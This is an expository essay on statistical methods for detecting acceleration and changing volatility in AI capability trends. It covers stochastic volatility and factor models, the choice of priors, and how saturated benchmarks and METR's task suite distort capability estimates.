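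They also checked the method on synthetic data, where they knew the truth. A typical run had 600 AI models over ten years and 30 benchmarks, and each AI model took a random quarter of the benchmarks. Capability rose in a straight line, with or without a later acceleration, and they added random noise. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of speed within two to three months when all AI models accelerated. Detection took about four times as long with four times the baseline noise as with half the baseline noise.

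But the method also reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of the runs that had none, and in as many as 54% under some conditions. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would only raise the probability of one from 50% to about 72%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study.

Such false alarms arise partly because the method searches for the most convincing break date. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research judgement of AI systems with that of human experts, shows how this search affects uncertainty. One of its measures doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and every 3 months afterwards. The 95% interval for the later doubling time is 2.3 to 4.8 months if the break date is fixed, but 1.7 to 5.0 months if the analysis chooses the date again in each resample. The wider interval is more appropriate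 because it accounts for uncertainty about the date, which nobody knew in advance.

Each synthetic run also kept the noise at a constant level, so the runs cannot show how the test behaves when volatility changes. A few large innovations near the end of a series can be mistaken for a steeper slope, and vice versa. Ho and colleagues also note that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single bend.

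### Whether the scale decides the answer

Even with the right series and trend, the measured change in volatility depends on the units. A monotone transformation of the scale keeps AI models in the same order but changes the distances between them. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 19 minutes and GPT-5 had one of about 137 minutes, so an innovation that lengthens the horizon by 10% adds about 2 minutes at the first level and 14 at the second. If innovations are 10% at both levels, volatility rises about sevenfold in minutes but doesn't change in logarithms. Both scales put the models in the same order, so we can't use a ranking to determine which scale is right.

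The objection is especially serious for the frontier, where capability rises with time. If innovations seem larger after 2024, progress may have become more volatile, or the scale may be stretched above an ECI of 140. An analyst could often make volatility constant, or make it fall, by stretching the scale differently.

The ECI's logistic formula fixes the spacing between scores, because any transformation other than a shift or a change of unit would make the curves no longer logistic. It therefore makes sense to compare an innovation in 2023 with one in 2026.

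This works only if the logistic curve is correct and has the same shape on every benchmark, apart from its position and steepness. Ho and colleagues also tried a model in which scores rise in a straight line from 0% to 100% and then stay there. It explained 86.8% of the variance, versus 86.4% for the logistic curve, and the two did about equally well in cross-validation, so there is little reason in the data to prefer either.

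The two curves imply different step sizes. With the straight line, going from 85% to 95% on a benchmark takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 60%, but with the logistic curve it takes three times as much. Using many benchmarks of different difficulty narrows the gap, and the broad upward trend would probably look similar with either curve. But volatility depends on how much individual steps differ, which is more sensitive to the choice of curve.

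A partial remedy is to express volatility as time. With a drift of 14 points a year and a volatility of 3, a typical innovation over one year equals 3/14 of a year, or about 11 weeks of progress. If the scale is stretched at some level, the drift and the innovations there grow by the same factor, so the figure in weeks barely changes as long as the stretch is gradual. However, this figure measures volatility relative to the speed of progress. If progress doubles in speed while volatility stays at 3 points, the figure falls to about 5 or 6 weeks.

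Another check is to compare developers at the frontier with those behind it, who reach the same levels later. OpenAI's o1 scored 142 in December 2024, and an update of DeepSeek-R1 reached almost the same level in May 2025. If the scale exaggerates steps in this range, both companies should show larger steps there. If progress was unusually erratic at a particular time, the larger steps should appear at the same date, whatever level each company had reached. Few developers have released enough well-measured AI models for this comparison, and those behind the frontier often copy the leaders' methods, which may make their progress smoother.

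## How a stochastic volatility model works

The state-space model in the previous section has one volatility, σ, for the whole series. A stochastic volatility model lets volatility change from one date to the next. For monthly readings it has two equations:

w(t) = exp(h(t)/2) × ε(t)

h(t) = μ + φ(h(t−1) − μ) + s × η(t)

Here w is the innovation in capability, as before, and ε and η are independent draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The hidden quantity h is the *log-variance*, the natural logarithm of the innovation's variance, so volatility is exp(h/2). The logarithm keeps volatility positive whatever value h takes.

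The parameter μ is the level h tends to return to, and exp(μ/2) is the median volatility. If the median is 3 ECI points per square root of a year, μ is the logarithm of 9, or about 2.2.

The *persistence* φ is the share of h's deviation from μ that remains the next month. With φ = 0.95, half of a deviation remains after about 13 months. With φ = 0, each month's volatility is unrelated to the last. With φ = 1, h is a random walk and doesn't tend to return to any level.

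The last parameter, s, is the standard deviation of the monthly shocks to h. If s is zero, h stays at μ and volatility is constant, so the ordinary state-space model is a special case of this one.

Together, φ and s determine how much volatility varies. The long-run variance of h equals φ² times itself plus s², so it is s²/(1 − φ²). For φ = 0.95 and s = 0.3, the variance is 0.92 and the standard deviation is 0.96. The logarithm of volatility is h/2, so its standard deviation is 0.48. It lies within 1.645 × 0.48 = 0.79 of its median 90% of the time, which means volatility stays within a factor of exp(0.79), or about 2.2, of its own median.

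With a median of 3, that is a range from 1.4 to 6.6. If volatility stayed at 1.4 for a year, the 90% margin on a one-year forecast would be about 2 points either way. If it stayed at 6.6, the margin would be about 11 points.

With φ = 0.5 and s = 0.83, volatility also stays within a factor of 2.2 of its median, but it fluctuates from month to month, and half of any rise is gone a month later. Only a persistent rise would justify the claim that progress has become more erratic.

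### Uneven gaps between releases

Frontier models come out at irregular intervals, so both equations need adjusting. If d is the number of months since the last release, the innovation's variance is exp(h) × d/12, since volatility is per square root of a year. The log-variance becomes

h(new) = μ + φ^d × (h(old) − μ) + a shock with variance s²(1 − φ^(2d))/(1 − φ²)

With φ = 0.95 and s = 0.3, 95% of the old deviation remains after a one-month gap, and the added shock has a standard deviation of 0.3. After a six-month gap, 74% remains and the shock's standard deviation is 0.65. After a very long gap, the old volatility doesn't help predict the new one.

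This version treats volatility as constant between two releases, which is inaccurate when the gap is long. *Stochastic Volatility* (Kim, Shephard and Chib, 1997) describes a more exact approach for exchange rates with missing days. The model runs at short regular steps and estimates the missing values along with the other unknowns. For AI, capability and volatility would both evolve every month, and a month without a release would have no reading.

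### How little one release reveals

To estimate h, we can square the innovation and take logarithms, which turns the first equation into

log w² = h + log ε²

This is linear in h, so log w² is a noisy measurement of the log-variance, just as a model's ECI score is a noisy measurement of capability. The noise term, log ε², has a mean of −1.27 and a variance of 4.93, more than five times the variance of h in the example.

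Suppose capability rises 3 points more than the trend over a year. The size of a standard bell-curve draw lies between 0.063 and 1.96 90% of the time, so this innovation is compatible with any volatility from 1.5 to 48. If we apply the Kalman filter to the logarithms, the estimate of h moves towards the new reading by only 0.92 / (0.92 + 4.93), or 16%. The 90% range for volatility narrows from a factor of 2.2 to about 2.1. In the earlier Kalman example, a single release moved the estimate of the frontier's level by 58% of the surprise. One good set of scores can therefore largely settle how capable the best model is while providing almost no information about volatility.

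More releases make the volatility estimate more precise, but only slowly. Even if volatility were constant, the trend known and capability measured perfectly, an estimate from n innovations would have a typical relative error of about 1/√(2n), or about 20% for 12 innovations and 2% for 1,000.

The Kalman filter also handles this noise badly, because it assumes a bell curve and the noise is lopsided. When ε is close to zero, log ε² is a large negative number. At a volatility of 3, an innovation of 0.1 points over a year gives a log w² that is 2.5 standard deviations below its mean. Values that low occur 2.7% of the time, but a bell curve would produce them only 0.6% of the time. The filter therefore treats a tiny innovation as much stronger evidence of low volatility than it is. If volatility is constant, the filter needs about two and a half times as many releases as an exact method to reach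 the same accuracy, which is a serious drawback when there are so few releases.

### The sampling loop

Kim and colleagues solved this problem by replacing the lopsided noise with a mixture of seven bell curves. They chose the weights, means and variances to make the mixture closely follow the true distribution. The curve with the largest weight, 34%, is centred 0.6 above the noise's mean. The curve that reaches furthest down is centred 10 below that mean and has a weight of less than 1%. These numbers are the same for every data set, so they don't need to be recalculated.

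If we knew which of the seven curves produced each noise value, every part of the model would follow a bell curve and the Kalman filter would be exact. We don't, so the method treats the curve behind each value as another unknown and draws it at random along with the rest. This is a form of *Markov chain Monte Carlo* that draws each group of unknowns in turn, given the current values of the others. After many rounds, the draws follow the posterior, the probability distribution of the unknowns given the data.

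For a series of capability estimates, the loop would be as follows:

1. Start with guesses for the volatilities and the parameters.
2. Draw a path for true capability, given the volatilities and the scores, and subtract the trend to get the innovations.
3. Take the logarithm of each squared innovation, after adding a small constant so that a value near zero does no harm. For each one, draw a label from 1 to 7, favouring the curves that best match the difference between the logarithm and the current h.
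4. Given the labels, draw the whole path of h at once.
5. Given that path, draw new values of μ, φ and s.
6. Go back to step 2, several thousand times.

Each pass produces one complete possible history of capability and volatility. To find the probability that volatility was higher in 2026 than in 2024, we would calculate the share of histories in which it was. Kim and colleagues did not need step 2 because they could observe changes in exchange rates directly. A full version for AI would also draw the trend.

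Step 4 makes the method efficient. An older method drew one month's h at a time, and since neighbouring values are nearly equal, each could move only slightly while its neighbours stayed fixed. Kim and colleagues compared the methods on 946 daily changes in the sterling-dollar exchange rate from 1981 to 1985. With the older method, about 387 draws of s carried as much information as one independent draw. Their best version, which also draws φ and s jointly, needed about 16 draws. Finally, they reweighted the draws to correct for the small difference between the mixture and the true noise, but this barely changed the estimates.

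The estimates for sterling were 0.98 for φ and 0.16 for s. At these values, volatility stays within a factor of about 1.9 of its median 90% of the time. The estimate of s, based on 946 observations, had a typical error of 0.03, about a fifth of its value.

### Inflation

In *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, Stock and Watson (2007) used this method to determine what had changed when American inflation became less erratic in the mid-1980s, a question much like the one about AI progress. They split quarterly inflation into a trend, whose changes persist, and a temporary part that is independent from one quarter to the next. In the state-space model for AI, the trend corresponds to true capability and the temporary part to measurement error.

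Each part has its own stochastic volatility, with φ = 1. The variance of the quarterly shocks to log-variance is fixed at 0.2 rather than estimated, so s is 0.45 per quarter.

Almost all the change in volatility was in the trend. The standard deviation of its quarterly innovations was about 0.5 percentage points from the mid-1950s to 1970 and nearly 1.5 from then until 1983. It fell sharply in the mid-1980s and was below 0.2 by 2004. The volatility of the temporary part hardly changed in fifty years.

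A simpler version of the model uses one set of constant volatilities before 1984 and another after. In this version, the expected squared error of a forecast for inflation four quarters ahead fell from 1.99 in the earlier period to 0.35 in the later one.

| Source of the squared forecast error | 1960–1983 | 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Future innovations in the trend | 1.57 | 0.13 |
| Uncertainty about the current trend | 0.32 | 0.13 |
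| Future temporary movements | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The values in the second row fell even though the temporary part was as noisy as before. When the trend is steadier, more of the old readings are still relevant, so the trend is easier to estimate. Conversely, if AI capability became more volatile, forecasters would be less sure of both its present and future levels.

Stock and Watson do not explain why the trend became less volatile. They mention monetary policy as the obvious candidate, but warn that obvious explanations are not always right. They had 208 evenly spaced quarterly observations, with large differences in volatility between decades. A smaller change in a shorter series would be much harder to detect with the same method.

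### Separate volatilities for the general factor and the specific parts

A single capability series can't show whether AI models have become more specialised. For that, the factor model needs several volatilities, one for the general factor and one for the specific part of each benchmark. When a new model comes out, the difference between its score on benchmark j and the score that the trend predicted is

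surprise = λ(j) × exp(h(0)/2) × ε(0) + exp(h(j)/2) × ε(j)

Here h(0) is the log-variance of innovations in the general factor, and h(j) is that of the specific part. Each follows its own equation of the kind given above. (For simplicity, releases here are evenly spaced and the previous level of the general factor is known.) The share of the surprise's variance that comes from the general factor is

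λ(j)² exp(h(0)) / [λ(j)² exp(h(0)) + exp(h(j))]

In a factor model with constant variances, the share of a benchmark's variance that comes from the general factor is called the communality. In a stochastic volatility model, this share changes over time, and so does the correlation between the surprises on two benchmarks, because the general factor is the only source of variation they have in common.

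In the earlier example, maths has a loading of 0.9 and a specific variance of 0.19, and coding has a loading of 0.8 and a specific variance of 0.36. We assume the general factor's innovations start with a variance of 1.

| What changes | Volatility of maths surprises | General share in maths | Correlation of maths and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 81% | 0.72 |
| General volatility doubles | 1.85 | 94% | 0.91 |
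| Specific volatilities double | 1.25 | 52% | 0.40 |
| Both double | 2.00 | 81% | 0.72 |

An ordinary factor model fitted separately to early and late surprises would not show the last change. It standardises the data each time, so it would give the same loadings and shares even though every surprise had doubled in size. To capture the change, a model has to include the volatilities as well as the shares.

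The data would also measure specialisation much more precisely than general volatility. Each release provides one innovation in the general factor but a separate specific part for each benchmark, so 12 releases and 12 benchmarks provide 144 specific parts. If these are independent and share a single volatility, the typical error in estimating it is about 6%, compared with 20% for the general factor. Adding benchmarks would improve the measurement of each general innovation but would not provide more of them.

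### Business cycles in nineteen countries

*Dynamic Factor Models with Time-Varying Parameters* (Del Negro and Otrok, 2008) builds a model of this kind for output growth in 19 developed countries from 1970 to 2005, with countries in place of benchmarks. A world factor affects every country, a European factor affects only the European ones, and the rest of each country's growth is specific to it. All the volatilities follow random walks. The loadings do too, because a country can become more or less sensitive to the world economy.

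They wanted to know whether growth had become steadier and whether the cause was international or domestic. Volatility fell in most countries, and the fall since 1970 was statistically significant in 14 of the 19 countries. Most of the fall happened in the 1980s in the United States, in the 1990s in Germany, and before about 1980 in Japan and France. International shocks explained much of it in the United States, Canada and Germany, while the causes in Britain and Italy were mainly domestic.

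Smaller world shocks alone cannot explain the declines in volatility, because they would have lowered the international part of every country's volatility at the same time. That part fell in Japan in the 1970s but in the United States only in the 1980s. A similar check would work for AI. If innovations in general capability have become larger, surprises should have grown at the same date on all benchmarks that load on the general factor.

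The model can't distinguish a doubling of every benchmark's loading, or responsiveness to general capability, from a doubling of the general factor's volatility, because both would produce the same scores. Del Negro and Otrok assume that changes in the loadings are independent across countries, so the model attributes any common change to the factor's volatility.

Newer versions let the size and direction of shocks interact. *Risk in a Data-Rich Model* (Caldara, Mumtaz and Zhong, 2026) studies 116 monthly American series from 1973 to 2023, using a model in which a shock to a factor can come with a shock to its volatility. This makes forecasts lopsided. For example, bad financial news that also raises uncertainty lowers the worst plausible outcome for industry more than it lowers the best one. If AI breakthroughs tend to raise volatility, forecasts of AI progress should have a wider margin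 above the central estimate than below it.

Nobody appears to have applied these models to AI scores yet, and they rely on much fuller data than those scores provide. *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* (Hiraki, Chib and Omori, 2026) uses 20 American series, each with a value for every quarter from 1960 to 2024, or 259 dates.

### Alternatives

Stochastic volatility is one of several ways to describe a series with some calm stretches and some wild ones. The main rival in finance is *GARCH* (generalised autoregressive conditional heteroscedasticity), which calculates each period's variance from the previous period. For example,

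variance = 0.9 + 0.1 × (last innovation)² + 0.8 × (last variance)

The long-run variance here is 9, so volatility is normally about 3. After an innovation of 9 points the variance rises to 0.9 + 8.1 + 7.2 = 16.2, and volatility to 4.0. After an innovation of zero, volatility falls to 2.8.

GARCH has no separate shock to volatility, so volatility can change only in response to the last innovation. This makes the model much easier to fit, which *Variational Heteroscedastic Volatility Model* (Yin, Saef and Barucca, 2022) gives as one reason for its popularity. The paper also points out that fitting GARCH to several series at once becomes impractical beyond about five series. A more basic problem for AI is that the formula needs the innovation itself, and we have only an estimate of it. If a new model's score were 9 points too high by luck, the formula would raise volatility just as it would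 after a real jump.

A second alternative is a single break, with one constant volatility before some date and another after it. This has few parameters and suits a sudden, lasting change. If there are eight innovations on each side of a date that the analyst chose in advance, the later ones would need a standard deviation about 1.9 times that of the earlier ones to show an increase in volatility in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

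Stock and Watson had picked 1984 because they already knew that the economy had changed around then, so they also searched every possible break date in the middle 70% of their sample, using the stricter threshold that such a search requires. They still rejected constant parameters at the 1% level. Their stochastic volatility model then showed that volatility had been moderate before 1970 and fell again after 1990, which the single break had hidden.

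Even when volatility is constant, innovations may be *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large ones are more common than under a bell curve. One large innovation then does not make another more likely, whereas under stochastic volatility large innovations cluster. A forecaster should therefore widen the margin of error after a large innovation if volatility is stochastic, but not if it is constant.

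Only the order of the innovations can distinguish these two explanations, and a short series contains little information about order. If three of twelve innovations are large and their positions are random, the three will be adjacent in 10 of the 220 possible arrangements, or about 5% of the time. Even a cluster this tight would therefore be only moderate evidence that volatility had changed.

Kim and colleagues fitted all of these models to the sterling data, except the single-break model. The *log-likelihood* is the natural logarithm of the probability that a fitted model gives to the data. A higher value means a better fit, and each extra point means the data are 2.7 times as probable under the model.

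| Model | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Constant volatility, bell curve | −1018.2 |
| Constant volatility, heavy tails | −964.6 |
| GARCH, bell curve | −928.1 |
| Stochastic volatility, bell curve | −918.6 |
| GARCH, heavy tails | −917.2 |

Adding heavy tails alone gives more than half of the improvement that stochastic volatility gives over the simplest model, so comparing only the first and fourth rows would overstate the evidence that volatility changes. The last two rows are practically tied once heavy-tailed GARCH's one extra parameter is taken into account. For the Japanese yen, heavy-tailed GARCH was clearly better, and the paper suggests adding heavy tails to the stochastic volatility model too.

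### Testing for constant volatility

The natural way to test whether volatility changes is to test whether s = 0. The standard approach compares the log-likelihoods of the models with and without this restriction, but its usual thresholds don't apply here, for two reasons. First, s can't be negative, so zero lies at the edge of its range. Second, if s is zero, h stays at μ, so φ has no effect on the data and we can't estimate it.

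Simulation avoids both problems. The analyst generates many artificial series with constant volatility and the same release dates as the real one, fits both models to each, and records how much better the less restricted model fits. If the improvement on the real data is larger than on 95% of the artificial series, the analyst rejects constant volatility at the 5% level. Kim and colleagues used this method to compare stochastic volatility with bell-curve GARCH. The advantage of stochastic volatility was larger on the sterling data than on any of 99 series generated from the GARCH model.

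The Bayesian version uses the *Bayes factor*, the ratio of the data's probability under one assumption to its probability under the other. The Bayes factor depends on the prior for s. The most common choice, an inverse-gamma prior on s², gives no probability to s = 0 and very little to nearby values, so using it amounts to assuming that volatility changes. A fairer prior for s is a normal distribution centred on zero. This works because replacing s with −s makes no difference to the model. The Bayes factor in favour of constant volatility is then the posterior density of s at zero divided by its prior density at zero.

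The width of this prior still matters. Suppose that the data point to an s of 0.2 with a typical error of 0.2.

| Standard deviation of the prior on s | Bayes factor for constant volatility |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 1.0 | 3.2 |

The data favour constant volatility over changing volatility by about three to one under the widest prior on s, but favour neither under the narrowest. The widest prior puts most of its probability on values of s that are far too large to fit the data, and this counts against the changing-volatility model as a whole.

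With many series, the analyst can estimate which volatilities change. *What Has Caused Global Business Cycle Decoupling* does this in a factor model of growth in 106 countries from 1961 to 2014. Such methods give each parameter a switch that is on if the parameter varies and off if it is constant. The share of draws with the switch on is the probability that the parameter varied.

### Why the prior matters in a short series

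A prior on s can act like extra data. The default prior of Kim and colleagues is equivalent to having already seen five shocks to h with an average square of 0.01, which corresponds to an s of 0.1. Suppose we could observe the shocks directly and their average square was 0.09, so that s is 0.3. With 945 shocks, the prior would have almost no effect and the estimate of s would be 0.30. With 12 shocks, the estimate of s² would be (5 × 0.01 + 12 × 0.09) / 17 = 0.066, which gives an s of 0.26.

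In practice we can't observe the shocks, so the prior has much more influence. The sampling loop draws the path of h using the current value of s, then draws a new s using that path. If s is small, the path is nearly flat, which makes the next s small too. Only the squared innovations can pull s away from these small values, and each one is a very noisy measure of volatility.

Del Negro and Otrok dealt with this by choosing a prior that, in their words, "stacks the deck against finding strong movements in the stochastic volatilities". Under this prior, volatility changes by only about 2.5% a quarter, or typically by a factor of 1.35 over the 36 years, and the prior has as much weight as the data. This makes the large declines they found more convincing. Stock and Watson's fixed value allows quarterly changes about nine times as large. Both choices were defensible with long series and big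 changes, but on a few dozen AI releases they could easily lead to opposite conclusions.

Before using a prior, we can calculate how much it lets volatility change over the period of interest. The figures below are for a random walk over two years.

| s per month | 90% range for the change in volatility |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | Within a factor of 1.2 |
| 0.1 | Within a factor of 1.5 |
| 0.3 | Within a factor of 3.4 |

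An analyst who fixed s at 0.05 would be very unlikely to find that volatility had doubled in two years, whatever the scores were, but with s at 0.3, a doubling would be unsurprising even before the analyst saw any data.

The prior on φ also needs care, because its meaning depends on the length of a time step. Kim and colleagues used a prior with a mean of 0.86 for daily exchange rates. Ku, Bloomfield and Kohn (2018), in *A flexible observed factor model with separate dynamics for the factor volatilities*, adopted it for data that include monthly share returns, and Hiraki and colleagues adopted it for quarterly economic series. At φ = 0.86, half of a change in volatility disappears within about five steps, which is a week of trading for daily data and more than a year for quarterly data. A long series can outweigh this prior, as the sterling estimate of 0.98 shows. With monthly steps and only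 a few AI releases, the prior would favour changes that mostly fade within half a year. A random walk is better for studying a lasting change, although it lets volatility drift without limit in long-range forecasts.

Any result for AI should therefore include estimates under several priors. This needn't mean rerunning the whole estimation, since Kim and colleagues show how to reweight the existing draws to match a new prior. If the posterior for s follows the prior each time, the scores contain too little information to show whether volatility has changed.

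## What saturated benchmarks do to the estimates

A volatility model can separate innovations from measurement error only if it assumes the right amount of error. That amount changes as AI models approach a benchmark's maximum score. If one AI model scores 98% and another 99%, the benchmark provides little evidence of whether the second is slightly or far more capable.

### How much a score reveals

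In the logistic model, the expected score p is σ(α(C − D)). Differentiating it with respect to capability gives the slope of the curve:

gain in expected score per ECI point = αp(1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a score of 50%, but 0.0475 at 95% and 0.0099 at 99%. On ARC-AGI, where α is 0.21, an extra ECI point therefore adds 5.3 percentage points to a score of 50% and only 0.2 to a score of 99%.

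Dividing the scatter of scores by this slope converts it into an error in capability. In Epoch AI's noise formula, the scatter is 2 × noise level × √(p(1 − p)), where the noise level is the standard deviation at a score of 50%. This gives

error in capability = 2 × noise level / (α√(p(1 − p)))

The table uses ARC-AGI's slope and an illustrative noise level of 0.05. The last column shows the error if the scatter stayed at 5 percentage points instead of shrinking near the ceiling.

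| Expected score | Gain per ECI point (percentage points) | Scatter (percentage points) | Error in capability (ECI points) | Error with constant scatter (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3 | 5.0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 24 |

As a score rises from 50% to 99%, the error in the estimate grows 5-fold under Epoch AI's formula and 25-fold with constant scatter. Scatter from luck on independent questions does shrink as the formula assumes, but scatter from other sources, such as differences in how testers run the benchmark, may shrink less.

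The errors are the same near 0% as near 100%, so a score of 1% is as uninformative as one of 99%. About 25 such scores provide as much information as a single score of 50%. An AI model with twelve scores of 50% on benchmarks like this one would have an error of about 0.3 ECI points. If ten of the twelve scores were 99% instead, the error would be 0.6.

Benchmarks with steep curves do not stay informative for long. If the frontier advanced 14 ECI points a year, it would take one year to go from 50% to 95% on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, and about seven more months to reach 99%. With WeirdML's slope of 0.08, the first rise would take more than two and a half years.

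### Calm scores and turbulent logits

Saturation can make steady volatility seem to fall or rise, depending on the scale. Suppose true volatility is always 3 ECI points per square root of a year, a new AI model comes out every six months, and the analyst has only the benchmark in the table. The analyst calculates volatility without correcting for measurement error, first from the raw scores and then from their logits, converted to ECI points.

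| Expected score | Apparent volatility of raw scores (percentage points) | Apparent volatility after the logit transformation (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 8 | 4.4 |
| 95% | 5 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 2 | 10.0 |

(These figures treat the curve as straight around each score.)

The raw scores become less volatile because the ceiling compresses real innovations along with the noise. The logit transformation undoes the compression for both, but by then the noise is much larger relative to the innovations. As a result, progress appears to become steadier in the raw scores but more erratic in the logits.

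Near a benchmark's ceiling, a single question can greatly change an AI model's estimated ability. On a 200-question test with ARC-AGI's slope, 197, 198 and 199 correct answers place the model 19.9, 21.9 and 25.2 ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty. In the middle of the scale, one more correct answer adds only 0.1 points. Near the ceiling, a lucky answer also raises the estimate more than an unlucky one lowers it, so luck can look like an occasional breakthrough.

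Giving each AI model its own measurement error in the state-space model removes most of this distortion, but it cannot recover the lost information, so the volatility estimate becomes less precise.

### Ceilings below 100% and floors above zero

The logistic formula assumes that scores can run from 0% to 100%. As Ho and colleagues note, errors in a benchmark can keep even a perfect model below 100%, and guessing lifts scores on multiple-choice tests above zero. A more general formula is

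expected score = floor + (ceiling − floor) × σ(α(C − D))

Suppose that 5% of the questions have wrong answer keys, so the ceiling is 95%. An AI model 22 ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty answers 99% of the valid questions correctly and scores 94%. The ordinary formula places it only 13 points above the difficulty, which understates its capability by more than seven months of progress. A model 10 points more capable would score less than 1 percentage point higher, and the formula would estimate a gain of only about 0.8 ECI points, so progress would seem to have almost stopped.

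In an index with many benchmarks, the other scores would show that these models are stronger. The predicted score would then be 99% with a scatter of 1 percentage point, so 94% would be five standard deviations too low. To accommodate that score, the fit could lower the model's estimated capability, flatten the benchmark's curve or raise the benchmark's noise level. With a constant scatter of 5 points, the same score would be only one standard deviation too low. Noise that shrinks near the ceiling therefore makes high scores more informative, but also makes the estimates more vulnerable to faulty questions.

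An AI model's success rate can also level off below 100%, because models occasionally fail at trivial tasks. METR defines a model's time horizon as the task length, measured in human working time, at which a fitted logistic curve predicts a 50% success rate. In March 2026, METR (2026) changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes and refitted its curve. The time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better. Failures on very easy tasks had made the original curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length.

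Ignoring a guessing floor makes weak models look too strong. On a four-option test with ARC-AGI's slope, an AI model with an expected score of 26% is about 20 points below the benchmark's difficulty, but the ordinary formula puts it only 5 points below. Subtracting 25 from the score and dividing the result by 75 corrects this on average. However, on a 200-question test, luck typically moves a score near the floor by 3 percentage points, so many weak models will score below 25% and get a negative rescaled score.

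New benchmarks cause a different problem when scores are near zero. A fit can overestimate their difficulty, as Ho and colleagues suspect theirs does. Errors in the scores can cause this. Suppose models with ECI scores of 140 and 150 score 1% and 2% on a new test. The logistic curve through both points has a difficulty of 205. If the second score were 2.5%, the difficulty would be 189, but if it were 1.5%, the difficulty would be 252. An error of half a percentage point can therefore raise the estimated difficulty by 47 points but lower it by only 16.

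Overestimating a benchmark's difficulty can later produce a false jump in estimated capability. With the difficulty estimated at 205, a new AI model that scored 20% on this test alone would appear to have an ECI of about 186. Refitting with more scores would lower the difficulty estimate, but the first ECI estimates could still suggest a breakthrough.

### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the standard error of that gap:

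saturation index = exp(−(gap / standard error)²)

The index is 1 when the top five models have equal scores and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. It was at least 0.7, the study's cutoff for a high value, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 for 14 of those. The share at or above 0.7 was 42.9% among benchmarks less than 24 months old and 54.5% among those more than 60 months old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Many benchmarks therefore saturate within two years, though a single snapshot does not show how long each one took.

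The figure of 29 depends heavily on how the paper calculates the standard error. It replaces the number of questions with its square root so that a few huge benchmarks do not dominate. For a test with 400 questions on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92%, this adjustment gives an index of 0.86, which is high saturation. The actual number of questions gives 0.05, which is low. Switching to the actual numbers left only 18.3% of the benchmarks in the same one of the paper's five categories, but barely changed their ranking (a correlation of 0.92). The ranking is therefore much more reliable than the claim that nearly half the benchmarks are saturated.

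The index also doesn't measure whether scores are near a ceiling. It would be high for a new test on which all five models score 2%, a situation Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. This hardly matters for estimating capability, since neither kind of test can separate the top models.

They found that larger tests saturate less, but their index partly guarantees this, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. They also found no benefit from keeping test questions private, but only four of their benchmarks were private, so they could easily have missed a real benefit.

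### The limit of METR's task suite

METR's time-horizon estimates became less precise as its test suite ran out of hard tasks. The suite had about 230 tasks in March 2026, none longer than 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, leaving too few failures to set an upper limit on its ability. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months.

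The estimate of 12 hours was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, which was released two months earlier. A trend of one doubling every four months predicts half a doubling in that time, so the innovation was the remaining half a doubling, a small fraction of the interval's width. Lee rightly says that we cannot tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

The estimate also depended on choices that matter less for weaker models. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. Correcting a mistake in the fitting method had already lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, but it affected earlier models less. Such a correction can change the measured speed-up as well as the horizons themselves.

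When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on 8 May 2026, it noted there that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". A volatility model should treat these measurements as lower bounds, which contain little information about the size of the latest innovation.

Time horizons may be misleading even where METR has plenty of tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard 228 tasks were for 26 AI models without assuming a fixed relation to human working time. Difficulty barely rose as task length increased from 2 to 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took a much smaller gain in capability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.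 A steady gain in capability would look like a burst of progress while models' horizons were between 2 and 30 minutes.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is *clipping*, which replaces extreme scores with slightly less extreme ones. Epoch AI replaces 100% with 99.9%, an arbitrary choice that can affect the estimates. With a slope of 0.21 and a noise level of 0.05, a perfect score on one benchmark implies a capability about 26 ECI points above that benchmark's difficulty. If Epoch AI used 99.99% instead, the figure would be about 29.

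Clipping also ignores the number of questions, since it changes a perfect score to 99.9% whether the test has 30 questions or 3,000. An AI model with a 95% chance of answering each question correctly will get a perfect score on the shorter test about one time in five, but almost never on the longer one.

Another approach is to require a minimum number of mid-range scores. Epoch AI, for example, requires at least four between 10% and 90%. This excludes AI models whose position would be little more than a guess. But the strongest new model may score near the ceiling on most old tests and near zero on the newest ones, so it may not enter the index until more results are available, and those results may come from tests that suit it.

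Dropping extreme scores would bias the estimates. If an AI model's expected score is 95% and the analyst discards everything above 95%, only the lower half of its possible results remains. Those results average about 93%, which makes the model look about 1.5 ECI points too weak. Epoch AI avoids this by keeping all the scores of a model that qualifies. Ho and colleagues kept only scores between 5% and 95% when they used synthetic data to test whether they could detect an acceleration, so their tests do not show how well detection works with saturated benchmarks.

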